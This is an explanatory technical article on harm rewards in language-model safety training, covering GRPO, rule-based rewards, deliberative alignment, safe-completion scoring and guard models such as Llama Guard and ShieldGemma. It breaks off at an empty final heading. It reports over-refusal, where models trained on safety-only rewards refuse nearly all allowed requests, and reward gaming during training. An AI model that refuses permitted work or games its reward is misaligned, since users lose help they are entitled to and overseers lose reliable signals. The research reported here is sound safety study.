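# Large language model judges, rule-based graders and small guard models as harm rewards

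## What is a harm reward, and what can supply it?

Large language models first learn to predict text, and that stage does not train them to treat a request for a phishing email differently from a request for a birthday poem. Developers teach that distinction afterwards, in part through reinforcement learning. The model writes a response, a scoring system gives the response a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The reward usually has several parts, such as one for helpfulness and one for correct formatting. The harm reward is the part that depends on how harmful the scoring system rates the response.

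The standard of harm comes from the developer's content policy, a set of written rules on which content is off limits and how the model should handle requests for it. These rules are more specific than a ban on dangerous topics. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) gives an example policy from OpenAI in which the model should briefly refuse to write malware, decline a request for suicide methods with sympathy, and comply when asked to classify a hateful sentence.

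### One training step

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) describes a small training run that started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. The run used a pool of 12,000 prompts, of which 40% were harmful, 30% were borderline and 30% were ordinary instructions. At each step, the model writes eight responses to each of 32 prompts, a grader (any model that scores responses for harm) scores all 256 responses, and an update adjusts the weights of the model being trained. The training is online because each step uses fresh responses from the updated model. After 300 steps, the grader has scored 76,800 responses.

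The update in that run follows a method called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which compares each response only with the other responses to the same prompt. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning models, gives the formula:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, $G$ is the number of responses to the prompt, and $A_i$ is the "advantage" of response $i$. Suppose four responses to a request for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi receive rewards of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the advantages are roughly +0.9, +0.9, −0.3 and −1.5. The update raises the probability of the responses with positive advantages and lowers the probability of the others, most of all the one that scored 0.1. A separate penalty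 keeps the model from moving too far from where it started.

Only score differences within a group count, so a group of equal scores provides no training signal. Groups often have equal scores. When Lee and colleagues rounded their grader's output to 0 or 1, 92% of the groups for harmful prompts provided no signal, compared with 70–75% when they used the grader's unrounded probability.

### Why people cannot do the scoring

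At a minute per response, a person would need 1,280 hours to score that one run, and training would stall at every step. The run is also tiny compared with the training of R1-Zero, for which DeepSeek sampled 16 outputs for each of 32 questions per step over 10,400 steps, about 5.3 million outputs in all. A program could score those because maths problems have known answers and code can be tested, but there is no comparable answer key or test for harm.

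The usual workaround is to have people judge a sample of responses in advance and then train a reward model to imitate their preferences. Mu and colleagues point out that these labels are expensive and become outdated when the policy changes. They also note that annotators fill gaps in the instructions with their own habits. In one experiment, some annotators favoured responses about self-harm that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other regions.

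Human annotators also often disagree. In a study by Lee and colleagues, two annotators labelled 200 responses under shared guidelines and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.21, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The sample deliberately included cases on which two automated graders disagreed, so agreement would presumably be higher on ordinary responses, but human labels are still an unreliable standard for evaluating any grader.

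### Two kinds of grader, and two differences

The remaining option is to have other models do the scoring. A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model, usually a large one, with instructions to grade a response. In OpenAI's rule-based rewards, for example, a large model answers yes or no to specific statements, such as "the response contains a short apology", and a formula turns the answers into a score. A guard model is a classifier, usually under about 10 billion parameters, trained only to label text safe or unsafe. Examples include Meta's Llama Guard 3 1B and Google's ShieldGemma 2B. Given the wifi request and a response to it, Llama Guard outputs "safe" or "unsafe".

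These graders differ in size and also in whether they read the content policy, a distinction that OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains. A conventional classifier is not given the policy. It learns from thousands of examples that people labelled under the policy, and infers the boundary between safe and unsafe content from what the unsafe examples have in common. Other graders take the policy as part of their input each time they run. When the policy changes, their developer only has to edit that text, whereas the developer of a conventional classifier has to collect new labels and retrain.

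Whether a grader can read rules does not depend strictly on its size. The gpt-oss-safeguard models apply whatever policy a developer supplies, and the smaller of them has 20 billion parameters, which is larger than a typical guard model but far smaller than a frontier system. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a guard model that takes a user-defined policy as input. Its training data varies the order of the rules and the length of the policy, and includes relevant rules that nobody has broken, so memorising one fixed list would not be enough. DeepSeek instead trained a safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. It gave the companion model for helpfulness the same architecture as R1 itself, so a grader that learns purely from labels can be as big as the model it grades. Jev, the commercial grader in Lee and colleagues' run, is harder to classify because it returns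 only a probability but receives the question it answers with each request.

This makes comparisons hard to interpret. If a large judge with the policy in its prompt outperforms a small guard model, we can't tell from that result alone whether the judge did better because of its extra parameters or the written policy.

### How graders go wrong

Suppose the trained model answers ten requests, of which the content policy allows five and forbids five. The model complies with four of the forbidden requests, producing four harmful responses, and refuses the remaining one. It answers three of the allowed requests and refuses two. That makes six safe responses, half of them refusals. A grader then flags five of the ten:

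| | Grader flags it | Grader passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful response | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Safe response | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The harmful response that got through is a false negative, and the two safe responses that the grader flagged are false positives. Precision is the share of flags that are right: 3 of 5, or 60%. Recall is the share of harmful responses that the grader catches: 3 of 4, or 75%. F1 combines precision and recall in a harmonic mean,

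$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.60 \times 0.75}{0.60 + 0.75} \approx 0.67$$

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a grader needs both high precision and high recall to get a high F1. If the grader had correctly flagged one response and no others, its precision would be 100% and its recall 25%. The ordinary average of those is 62.5%, but F1 is 40%.

In training, a false negative rewards the model for a harmful response, and a false positive penalizes it for a good one. Suppose both false positives here were helpful answers to requests that only sound violent, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. The model can avoid the penalty by refusing such requests in future. The result is over-refusal, which means declining requests that the content policy allows. In the example, the model already over-refuses 2 of 5 allowed requests, or 40%, but the table does not show this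 because a refusal is a safe response.

A real grader can make far more errors of one kind than the other, and a single accuracy figure would not show this. On WildGuardTest, a public set of human-labelled responses, Lee and colleagues found that Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses and never confidently flagged a harmless one.

F1 has another use that is easy to confuse with this one. Mu and colleagues grade the trained model with an F1 that combines two rates other than precision and recall: the share of its responses without disallowed content and the share of allowed requests that it does not refuse. In a human evaluation, their baseline trained on human safety labels scored 100% on the first and 84.7% on the second, for an F1 of 91.7.

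### Why safety alone is a bad reward

The simplest harm reward is 1 if the response is safe and 0 if it is not. A polite refusal always earns 1, so a model that refuses everything gets the maximum reward on every prompt. A model that refuses only harmful requests cannot score higher.

In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen Team trained Qwen3-4B, a small chat model, on harmful prompts alone, with a reward of 1 whenever the team's guard model labelled the output safe. A different guard model then rated 100% of the responses safe, up from 64.7%. Refusals rose from 12.9% to 96.6% (both figures are for the model without its reasoning mode). The test set held 2,000 harmful prompts and only 210 benign ones, so these are better read as overall refusal rates than as rates of over-refusal. The team also tried a combined reward, in which a separate model scored helpfulness and the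 formula capped the score at −10 for unsafe output and −5 for a refusal. The model trained this way refused 5.3% of the time, and the second guard model rated 98.1% of its responses safe. A large Qwen model, used as a stricter judge, rated 86.5% safe, against 99.7% for the model that refused nearly everything, so the combined reward gave up some safety.

The same collapse can happen by accident. The first model that Mu and colleagues trained on human safety labels refused every allowed request in their evaluation set, and so got a "perfect" safety score. They traced the fault to the comparison data. Only a third of the examples for allowed requests included a low-ranked refusal, so the reward model learned to score refusals almost as highly as real help. The safety data had this effect even though it made up only 1% of the reward model's training set.

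The common remedy is to train on both harmful and harmless prompts and score them differently. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) uses a moderation classifier's harm score on harmful prompts and a general preference model on harmless ones. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, mix the two kinds of prompt for the same reason, to stop the model from collapsing into strict refusal. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a judge that passes a refusal or a redirection on a harmful request, but only an answer on a harmless one.

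Mixing harmless tasks into the training reduces the trade-off but doesn't remove it. Reflection used one harmless task for every five harmful ones. During reinforcement learning, its safety-trained model got 8.3% better at refusing harmful requests and 10.5% worse at answering harmless ones, in relative terms. A later stage, which merged that model's behaviour with that of a second model trained for reasoning and agentic work, restored most of the lost helpfulness but erased about half the gain in refusals.

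### Training on the worst outcomes

Ordinary training maximises the average reward, and an average can hide a disaster. Imagine one model whose responses all score 0.9, and another that scores 1.0 on 990 responses out of 1,000 and 0 on the other ten. The second model has the better average, 0.99, and ten catastrophes. A tail-risk objective weights the worst few percent of outcomes instead. The best-known version, conditional value at risk, is simply the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of responses:

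$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid R \le q_\alpha]$$

where $R$ is the reward and $q_\alpha$ is the score below which a fraction $\alpha$ of responses fall. With $\alpha$ at 1%, the steady model gets 0.9 and the erratic one gets 0. Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, brought this measure into language-model training, and Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, extend it so that a user can choose $\alpha$ after training.

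Some evidence suggests that the choice of objective matters a great deal. *TAP* (Dong, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on harmless requests that occasionally conceal a hazard, using a tail-weighted objective, which gives worse outcomes more weight. On one benchmark, Qwen3-8B caused harm in 31.2% of the hazardous episodes before training, 86.3% after average-reward training and none after tail-weighted training. OLMo-3-7B improved much less, with a tail-weighted figure of 27.9%, down from 34.4%. These were tool-use tasks, and the effect may not be the same size for harmful text.

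A tail-risk objective also depends much more on the grader's accuracy, because the grader's scores determine which responses are in the tail. Suppose ten responses in 1,000 are severely harmful, and the grader misses three of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It then gives low scores to about 17 responses, of which about ten are false alarms. The three it missed never enter the worst 1%, and much of the training pressure falls on the false alarms. Small batches make this worse, because the worst 1% of a 256-response step is only two or three responses.

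### What to compare

The choice between graders depends on accuracy, cost, delay and resistance to being fooled. Accuracy determines how often the reward pushes training in the wrong direction, and on which responses. Cost is the price of one reward call (a single request to the grader) multiplied by tens of thousands or millions of calls, though the total can be low. Lee and colleagues paid about $2 in grader calls for a whole run. Delay matters because an update needs its scores, and OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard can be slow and require a lot of computing power. Resistance to being fooled matters because training is in effect a search for whatever scores well, including gaming, where the score rises without the improvement it should measure. To limit gaming, DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final round of reinforcement learning.

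## How does a large model turn written rules into a reward?

Rule-based rewards turn a large judge model's yes-or-no answers into a score. OpenAI began using them around the launch of GPT-4, according to its *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*. Mu and colleagues describe the method's rules, mathematics and data.

Two earlier methods were similar. Anthropic's Constitutional AI also used a model for feedback, but gave it broad principles such as "choose the response that is less harmful", leaving it to decide what counts as harm. DeepMind's dialogue system Sparrow used specific rules but needed people to annotate more than 14,000 conversations. Both projects then trained a reward model on the resulting judgements. In OpenAI's method, the judge scores new responses during reinforcement learning, so no second model has to learn the rules from examples.

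### From a policy to yes-or-no questions

Mu and colleagues split the content policy into two parts. One part sorts requests into categories within four areas: erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. The other part, the behaviour policy, assigns each category one of three response types:

- A hard refusal is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help, with nothing added.
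- A soft refusal also declines, but acknowledges the user's emotional state. It applies when a user expresses a wish to self-harm or asks for methods.
- "Comply" means answering the request in full.

The last type includes ordinary requests and requests near the edge of the policy, such as a translation of a hateful text or a story in which the main character dies by suicide. Cautious models tend to over-refuse these borderline requests.

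Each response type has a description of a good response, and the researchers broke these descriptions into 21 propositions, such as "contains a short apology", "contains judgmental language" and "provides a response to at least some part of the request". The same proposition can count for or against a response, depending on the response type. Encouraging the user to seek professional help is required in a soft refusal but is a flaw in a hard refusal.

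The split is meant to improve accuracy. In the researchers' experience, language models are more reliable at a specific task, such as spotting an apology, than at rating a response against a long, multilayered policy. They give no figures for this observation.

The split into 21 propositions also helps less with harm than it might seem to, because most of them concern tone, format or whether the model complied. Only one directly concerns whether the response contains disallowed content, and the grader must still apply the whole content policy at once to judge it.

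### From answers to a score

To check one proposition, the grader receives the request, the response, a description of the policy and a few solved examples (a "few-shot" prompt), with an instruction to output only "yes" or "no". The proposition's value is the probability the grader gives to "yes", such as 0.9, rather than the word itself, so a doubtful case gets a different value from a clear one.

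Mu and colleagues used a "helpful-only" model as the grader, which OpenAI had fine-tuned on helpful conversations without adding safety training. It had higher precision at labelling disallowed content, but they don't explain why. One plausible reason is that a model trained to refuse treats a sensitive topic as a warning sign, and so flags harmless text about it.

Human labels come in at this stage. The researchers labelled 518 responses by hand, recording which propositions were true of each: 268 responses to requests that call for compliance, 132 for hard refusals and 118 for soft ones. They ran each grader prompt on this set, looked at the mistakes, rewrote the prompt and ran it again. (The finished prompts worked much less well with smaller graders.)

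The propositions also feed into five classes, which all three response types share. For a request to write malware, responses in the five classes might look like this:

| Class | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Desired behaviour, no disallowed content | "Sorry, I can't help with that." |
| Minimum acceptable style | Desired behaviour with a flaw of style | The same refusal plus a reference to company guidelines |
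| Unacceptable | Undesired behaviour, but logical and without disallowed content | A refusal that calls the request reprehensible |
| Illogical | Does not follow from the conversation | A change of subject to pizza |
| Disallowed | Disallowed content anywhere in the response | Working malicious code |

The probability of a class is the product of the probabilities of its propositions, rescaled so that the probabilities of the five classes add up to 1. For example, a hard refusal must contain an apology, state an inability to comply and add nothing else. If the grader assigns each of these a probability of 0.95, the product is 0.95³, or about 0.86, before rescaling and deductions for any flaws. If the response clearly fails one of them, the product is close to zero.

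Both the proposition probabilities and the class probabilities then serve as features, the inputs to the final score. Hard refusals have 20 features, soft refusals 23 and compliance 18. The total reward for a response $c$ to a prompt $p$ is

$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c) = R_{\text{rm}}(p,c) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

where $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the score from an ordinary reward model that OpenAI trained on human judgements of helpfulness, $\phi_i$ is the value of feature $i$, and $w_i$ is that feature's weight. The sum on the right is the rule-based reward. It serves as the harm reward, although it also scores manners.

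### Fitting the weights

The helpfulness model cannot be relied on to rank responses to harmful requests, because its training data contained no such requests. Mu and colleagues found no separation between its scores for perfect refusals, poor refusals and harmful answers. The rule weights therefore have to be large enough to rank these responses correctly.

The researchers found those weights using about 6,700 prompts with four synthetic responses each. For a prompt that calls for a hard refusal, the four might be one ideal refusal, two refusals with randomly chosen flaws and one harmful answer. The researchers specified what each response should contain and had the helpful-only model write it, so they knew the correct ranking without asking anyone to label it.

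The fitting procedure then minimises a hinge loss over pairs of responses in which $c_a$ should rank above $c_b$:

$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(p,c_a,c_b)\in\mathcal{D}} \max\bigl(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(p,c_b) - R_{\text{tot}}(p,c_a)\bigr)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of pairs. A pair adds nothing to the loss if the better response scores at least 1 higher than the worse one. Otherwise, the loss grows with the shortfall.

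Suppose a user asks for malware (the numbers here are invented). The helpfulness model scores an ideal refusal at −0.5 and a harmful answer at 1.0, so the pair's loss is 1 + 1.0 − (−0.5) = 2.5. The full reward adds two features to each score, the probability of "ideal" with a weight of 2 and the probability of "disallowed" with a weight of −3. The grader gives a 90% probability that the refusal is ideal and a 95% probability that the answer is disallowed. For simplicity, the other two probabilities are zero.

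$$\text{Refusal: } -0.5 + 2 \times 0.9 = 1.3 \qquad \text{Harmful answer: } 1.0 - 3 \times 0.95 = -1.85$$

The refusal now scores 3.15 higher than the harmful answer, and the loss is 0. A third response, a refusal that scolds the user, might start at −0.4 and have a 10% chance of being ideal. Its total is −0.2. That is 1.5 below the ideal refusal and 1.65 above the harmful answer, so those pairs add no loss either.

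Because the loss stops at zero, fitting does not push the weights higher than the ranking requires. A standard penalty on large weights also helps keep them small. An oversized rule-based reward would outweigh the helpfulness score, and OpenAI says it aims to enforce safety preferences without affecting the final score more than necessary. The researchers also tried setting the weights by hand, but the resulting models generally over-refused more.

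Fitting the weights takes a couple of minutes on an ordinary laptop because there are at most 23 of them. About 300 prompts per category would have been enough.

Developers can also test the reward before reinforcement learning by counting how often it ranks a worse response above the ideal one on held-out prompts. With the largest grader, Mu and colleagues measured error rates of 0.3% for hard refusals, 0.5% for soft refusals and 1.5% for compliance. These rates are probably too low, because the researchers had used the rule-based grader itself, along with other filters, to check that each synthetic response had the intended traits, and had regenerated those that failed. Responses that the grader tends to misclassify were therefore less likely to reach the test.

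### A judge that reads the specification

In December 2024 OpenAI introduced a different approach for its o-series reasoning models, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) starts from the complaint that models have to reverse-engineer the rules from labelled examples. The remedy is to teach the trained model the text of the rules:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data.
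2. Developers put the relevant part of the safety specification into the prompt and collect responses whose reasoning refers to it. They then delete the specification from the prompt.
3. They fine-tune the model on these examples, so that it learns to recall the rules without having them in front of it.
4. Reinforcement learning then improves how the model uses its reasoning.

The judge filters the examples before step 3 and supplies the reward in step 4, with access to the specification both times. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe it as a reasoning model, so it can work through the rules before giving a verdict.

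The judge lacks the fixed list of propositions and fitted weights that were central to the rule-based method, so it must weigh the rules against each other itself. Mu's team had split up the policy because language models did badly with long, layered instructions. Reasoning models presumably cope better, and each prompt needs only the part of the specification for its safety category. OpenAI reports strong results for the trained models but doesn't compare the two kinds of grader directly.

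Deliberative alignment also removes the hand-labelled responses. The essay *On Deliberative Alignment* objects that a model is in effect judging its own outputs during training, so any mistake in the starting conditions becomes entrenched and spreads. OpenAI's diagram shows the judge as a separate component, but if the judge and the model that writes the examples make the same mistake in interpreting a rule, the filter will pass the error and the reward will reinforce it. The 518 human labels in the rule-based method offer at least a small check against this. In deliberative alignment, the comparison with human judgement comes after the training loop and finds only the errors that people can recognise.

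The judge does not have to be a large model. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, reproduced the recipe on open models. They used Llama Guard 3 8B, a guard model, as both the filter and the reward, partly to save money.

### Helpfulness multiplied by safety

For GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI kept most of this training process but changed the reward. The older training taught models to decide whether to comply or refuse, which Yuan and colleagues argue works badly for "dual-use" requests, those with both innocent and harmful purposes. Their alternative, safe-completion training, scores the content of the response. OpenAI's announcement of the method, *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, describes it as part of a line of work that began with rule-based rewards for GPT-4.

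The new reward for response $i$ is a product:

$$r_i = h_i \times s_i$$

The safety score $s_i$ runs from 0 for a severe or definite violation to 1 for full compliance with the specification, with minor or borderline violations in between. The helpfulness score $h_i$, also from 0 to 1, rewards a response for doing what the user asked or for serving the user's wider interests with a reasoned refusal and useful alternatives. Both graders see the prompt and the final response but not the model's reasoning. OpenAI generally tries to avoid showing graders the reasoning during reinforcement learning, because a model that learns to write reasoning that scores well becomes harder to monitor.

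Multiplying the safety and helpfulness scores makes the reward zero whenever the safety score is zero, however helpful the response is. Rule-based rewards add the scores instead, so a very high helpfulness score can outweigh a safety penalty unless the weights are large enough. Multiplication also leaves little reward for a curt refusal, which is perfectly safe but has a low $h$, so a model can no longer get the maximum reward by refusing everything.

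If every response in a group is a severe violation, the product gives them all a score of zero, so a group-relative update such as GRPO cannot favor the less helpful violations. A sum could still give these responses different scores.

### One borderline response under three schemes

Yuan and colleagues give an example of a dual-use request. A user wants the battery type, current and wiring needed to ignite a small pyrotechnic charge from 25 metres away. The user might be preparing a fireworks display or building a bomb. Consider three possible responses:

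- a bare refusal
- a refusal that refers the user to manufacturers' data sheets and licensed technicians
- a general explanation of firing circuits that includes one typical figure for the current

The third is the borderline case. The scores below are invented. The rule-based rows reuse the weights from the malware example, and the deliberative alignment rows simplify the judge's verdict to 1 if the response was right to refuse or comply and 0 if it was wrong. Scores are comparable only within a row.

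| Scheme | Bare refusal | Refusal with alternatives | General answer with one figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based, request labelled "hard refusal" | −0.5 + 2(0.9) = 1.3 | 0.2 + 2(0.1) = 0.4 | 0.6 − 3(0.4) = −0.6 |
| Rule-based, request labelled "comply" | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 + 2(0.5) − 3(0.4) = 0.4 |
| Deliberative alignment, if the model should refuse | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Deliberative alignment, if the model should comply | 0 | 0 | 1 |
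| Safe-completion | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 |

Under rule-based rewards, the label of the request determines whether the borderline answer ranks first or last, so if the label is wrong, even a perfect grader rewards the wrong behaviour. Mu and colleagues used an automatic classifier to assign these labels in their experiments. People agreed with it on 90% of the prompts it labelled "hard refusal" and 85% of those it labelled "comply".

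The comply-or-refuse version of deliberative alignment also depends on how a request is worded. OpenAI's o3, which was trained this way, gave full specifications in response to a neutrally worded request but refused a more sinister-sounding request for the same information.

The safe-completion reward doesn't need such a label, though intent still matters because the policy requires a refusal when a user states a plan to cause harm. The ranking depends on how finely the grader can judge severity. At a safety score of 0.6, the borderline answer loses to the refusal with alternatives, but above about 0.86 it wins, since 0.7 × 0.86 is roughly 0.6. Yuan and colleagues describe the goal as maximum helpfulness within strict safety constraints, but the formula allows a helpful response with a minor violation to beat a less helpful one with none.

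The middle column reflects a change in the rules as well as in the arithmetic. GPT-5's actual reply to this request declined to give figures, cited fire-safety standards and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers. The extra content and the reference to regulations would both have been flaws under the 2024 rules for a hard refusal, but the 2025 reward encourages them.

### How large are these graders?

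OpenAI has disclosed little about the size of its graders. Mu and colleagues say the grader in their main experiments was comparable in size to GPT-4, but give no parameter count. They describe three smaller models only by training compute, which was roughly 0.5%, 0.1% and 0.001% of the large model's. The deliberative alignment announcement doesn't give the judge's size.

Yuan and colleagues call the two graders used to train GPT-5 "reward models" and don't give their sizes. Either could be a prompted judge with the specification in its input or a scorer that OpenAI trained for the purpose. GPT-5's results are evidence for a reward that grades severity, but without the sizes they don't show whether the grader has to be large. Of the three OpenAI methods, only rule-based rewards have a published comparison of grader sizes.

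### What written rules make easier, and what they miss

A judge that is given written rules can apply even a large revision to them without new labels. For example, OpenAI rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour between o3 and GPT-5, changing the test from whether the user seemed to want advice or instructions for wrongdoing to whether the response would materially lower the barrier to harm. A question about the methods of car thieves now gets a broad overview instead of a refusal.

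Mistakes are also easier to fix. The first model Mu and colleagues trained refused every allowed request. They found the fault only after a full run of reinforcement learning, and had to repair the data and train again. A developer who finds a bad grader prompt can rewrite it, and the correction applies to every later score. With so few weights, the developer can also trace a strange score to the proposition that caused it.

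After editing the rules, the developer must write a prompt for any new proposition and test it on some labelled examples. The trained model also needs further training before its behaviour changes, because the edit changes only the reward. Teaching a model to apply rules also requires human judgement. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner, its internal policy-reading classifier, by rewarding it for matching human experts' decisions. The company also found that conventional classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, the public version of that tool.

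Rules are harder to use for behaviour that is difficult to state as propositions. "Contains a short apology" is easy to check, but nobody has a list of yes-or-no questions that defines a good essay. Mu and colleagues suggest using rules for whatever developers can specify and leaving other qualities to a reward model trained on human preferences. Their own formula does this, using $R_{\text{rm}}$ for general quality.

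That division works less well when the rules miss a kind of harm. The helpfulness model isn't meant to penalise harmful responses, so a response can earn a high total reward if no rule covers the harm. *On Deliberative Alignment* makes the related point that training of this kind would prevent deception only as far as the deception contradicts the written specification.

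## How does a small guard model judge a response?

A guard model is a small language model that its developer has fine-tuned on conversations labelled safe or unsafe by people or larger models. It receives a template containing a short list of harm categories and one exchange, and it outputs a verdict of a few words.

Meta set the pattern in December 2023. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on a template with four parts:

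| Part | Contents in their example |
|---|---|
| Task | Check the model's messages for unsafe content |
| Categories | A numbered list, such as "Violence and Hate" and "Criminal Planning", with brief notes on what the model may and may not do |
| Conversation | A user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the model suggests stealing one from a zoo |
| Output format | "safe" or "unsafe", then the codes of any violated categories on a second line |

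Llama Guard's output here is "unsafe", followed by "O3", the code for criminal planning. If the task line specifies the user's message instead, the output is "safe", because wanting to buy a tiger breaks no rule on the list. A harm reward needs only the version that checks the response. The first word is the yes-or-no verdict, so its probability can serve as a score.

Meta's in-house red team, which normally tries to provoke harmful output, labelled 13,997 prompts and responses. Training used three quarters of these and took only 500 steps on one machine with eight GPUs.

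### Where the boundary comes from

The list of categories is much less detailed than a content policy, and the guard learns most of the boundary between safe and unsafe from the labels. Under Meta's guidelines for Llama Guard's suicide and self-harm category, for example, a response to a user who expresses an intent to self-harm is a violation if it has no links to health resources, however supportive it is. Only 96 of the labelled responses fell into this category, compared with 4,292 for criminal planning. After the split, the guard had roughly 70 violations to learn this fairly subtle rule from.

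A developer can still change some of the guard's behavior by editing the template. During training, Inan and colleagues sometimes deleted a violated category from the list and changed the label to "safe", so that the guard would learn to ignore harms that the list leaves out. Switching off a whole category should therefore be easy. Changing what counts as a violation within a category is harder, because the guard learned that from its training examples. Inan and colleagues had some success with describing new categories in the template, but *DynaGuard* (2025), which introduces a guard for user-written policies, describes Llama Guard's ability to do this without examples as limited outside toxicity. According to Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral*, most guards have to be retrained to apply a new set of rules.

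*Verdict Without the Rule* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) tested how much models' verdicts depend on the written rule. The researchers gave five models cases from 20 regulatory and platform-policy domains, then deleted the governing rule, swapped it for one from another domain or reversed its obligations. Llama Guard 3 8B changed its verdict about 1.3% of the time. The test was harsh on Llama Guard because the researchers had replaced its usual categories with compliance rules that Meta never trained it on. It called almost everything compliant and was right 51% of the time, so its verdicts had little room to change. The four general-purpose models also changed their verdicts in only 7–9% of cases, though they were right about 90% of the time. The result is weak evidence about how Llama Guard uses its own categories, but it suggests that adding a new rule to the prompt won't make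 the guard follow it.

Retraining can also make a guard miss more harmful responses. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) relabelled 19,033 borderline responses as safe so that their guard would flag fewer harmless ones. The false positive rate halved, but recall fell by 17 points because the guard began to treat whole topics as safe. They then paired every safe response with an unsafe one that answered the same prompt in similar words but contained real help with the harm.

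### Shrinking a guard to fit on a phone

Llama Guard 3 1B, from 2024, applies the same design to a much smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B. Microsoft's catalogue page for the model, *Llama-Guard-3-1B*, lists 13 hazard categories from MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. Each category has a code, such as S1 for violent crimes or S2 for non-violent crimes. Like the original, the guard outputs "safe" or "unsafe", followed by any category codes that apply.

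Meta also made a compressed version, Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4. Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4*, describe how they reduced the file to about a seventh of its size:

| Step | Change | Size afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Llama 3.2 1B with 16 bits per weight | 2.8 GB |
| Pruning | 12 layers instead of 16, and narrower layers | 2.1 GB |
| Quantisation of the main layers | 4 bits per weight | 0.9 GB |
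| Quantisation of the input word table | 4 bits per weight | 0.5 GB |
| Output pruning | 20 possible output tokens instead of 128,000 | 0.44 GB |

Pruning removes the parts of a network that contribute least. The researchers ran a few thousand batches of text through the model to estimate how much each layer changes its input, and cut four of the 16 layers. Quantisation stores each weight less precisely. With 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 values, and each group of 256 weights shares a scaling factor that stretches those values to the right range. For the main layers, the researchers applied this rounding during fine-tuning so the model could adjust to it.

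The last step works only because the model is a guard. A chatbot needs its whole vocabulary, whereas Llama Guard needs "safe", "unsafe", the category numbers and a few separators. (A token is a word or a piece of one.)

The researchers also used distillation to recover performance lost in compression. They trained the small model to match the output probabilities of an 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard, which raised its F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) by 1.3 points over ordinary fine-tuning. The finished guard scored about the same in English as the uncompressed 1B version.

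Running only on a Motorola phone's main processor, the 440 MB guard model produced at least 30 tokens per second and its first token within 2.5 seconds. The time to the first token matters more for a guard, because that token already contains the verdict. A training run would normally use a faster chip, where a model this small would take up very little memory beside the model it grades.

Fedorov and colleagues recommend the 8B model if a developer has the resources to run it. They also warn that some categories, including defamation, intellectual property and elections, may require up-to-date factual knowledge. A model with a billion parameters may lack the facts needed to check, for example, a claim about when a polling station closes.

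### One question for each harm

Google's guard model checks for one kind of harm at a time. *ShieldGemma* (2024), by Google's ShieldGemma Team, describes versions with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, all fine-tuned from Gemma 2 models. It defines six harm types: sexually explicit content, hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, violence, and obscenity and profanity. Google trained on all six but reported no results for the last two, which had only 70 and 40 examples in the test data.

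The template contains the user's request, the response and one principle, for example that the chatbot must not generate content that promotes hate on grounds such as race or religion. It ends by asking whether the response violates the principle, and the model outputs "Yes" or "No". The probability of a violation is

$$P(\text{violation}) = \frac{e^{\text{LL}(\text{Yes})/T} + \alpha}{e^{\text{LL}(\text{Yes})/T} + e^{\text{LL}(\text{No})/T} + 2\alpha}$$

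where LL is the log of the probability that the model gives to each word. In Google's tests, the temperature $T$ was 1 and $\alpha$ was 0, which reduces the formula to the share of "Yes" in the total for the two words. If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.63 and "No" 0.27, the result is 0.63/0.90, or 0.70. A positive $\alpha$ pulls the result towards 0.5. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, it would be 0.66.

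To get one overall score, Google takes the highest probability across the harm types. A response that scores 0.02 for hate, 0.05 for harassment, 0.01 for sexual content and 0.70 for danger gets 0.70. Each response needs four reward calls, one for each harm type, so the 76,800 responses in the first section's small training run would need 307,200 calls.

ShieldGemma's training set was also small. Google generated about 120,000 examples with language models, added 14,000 from an existing public dataset, and selected 15,000 that were varied and mostly hard for an earlier model to classify. Three people rated each example, and the majority decided its label. Google used 10,500 of them for training, about half of which included responses.

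### A third label, and a separate one for refusals

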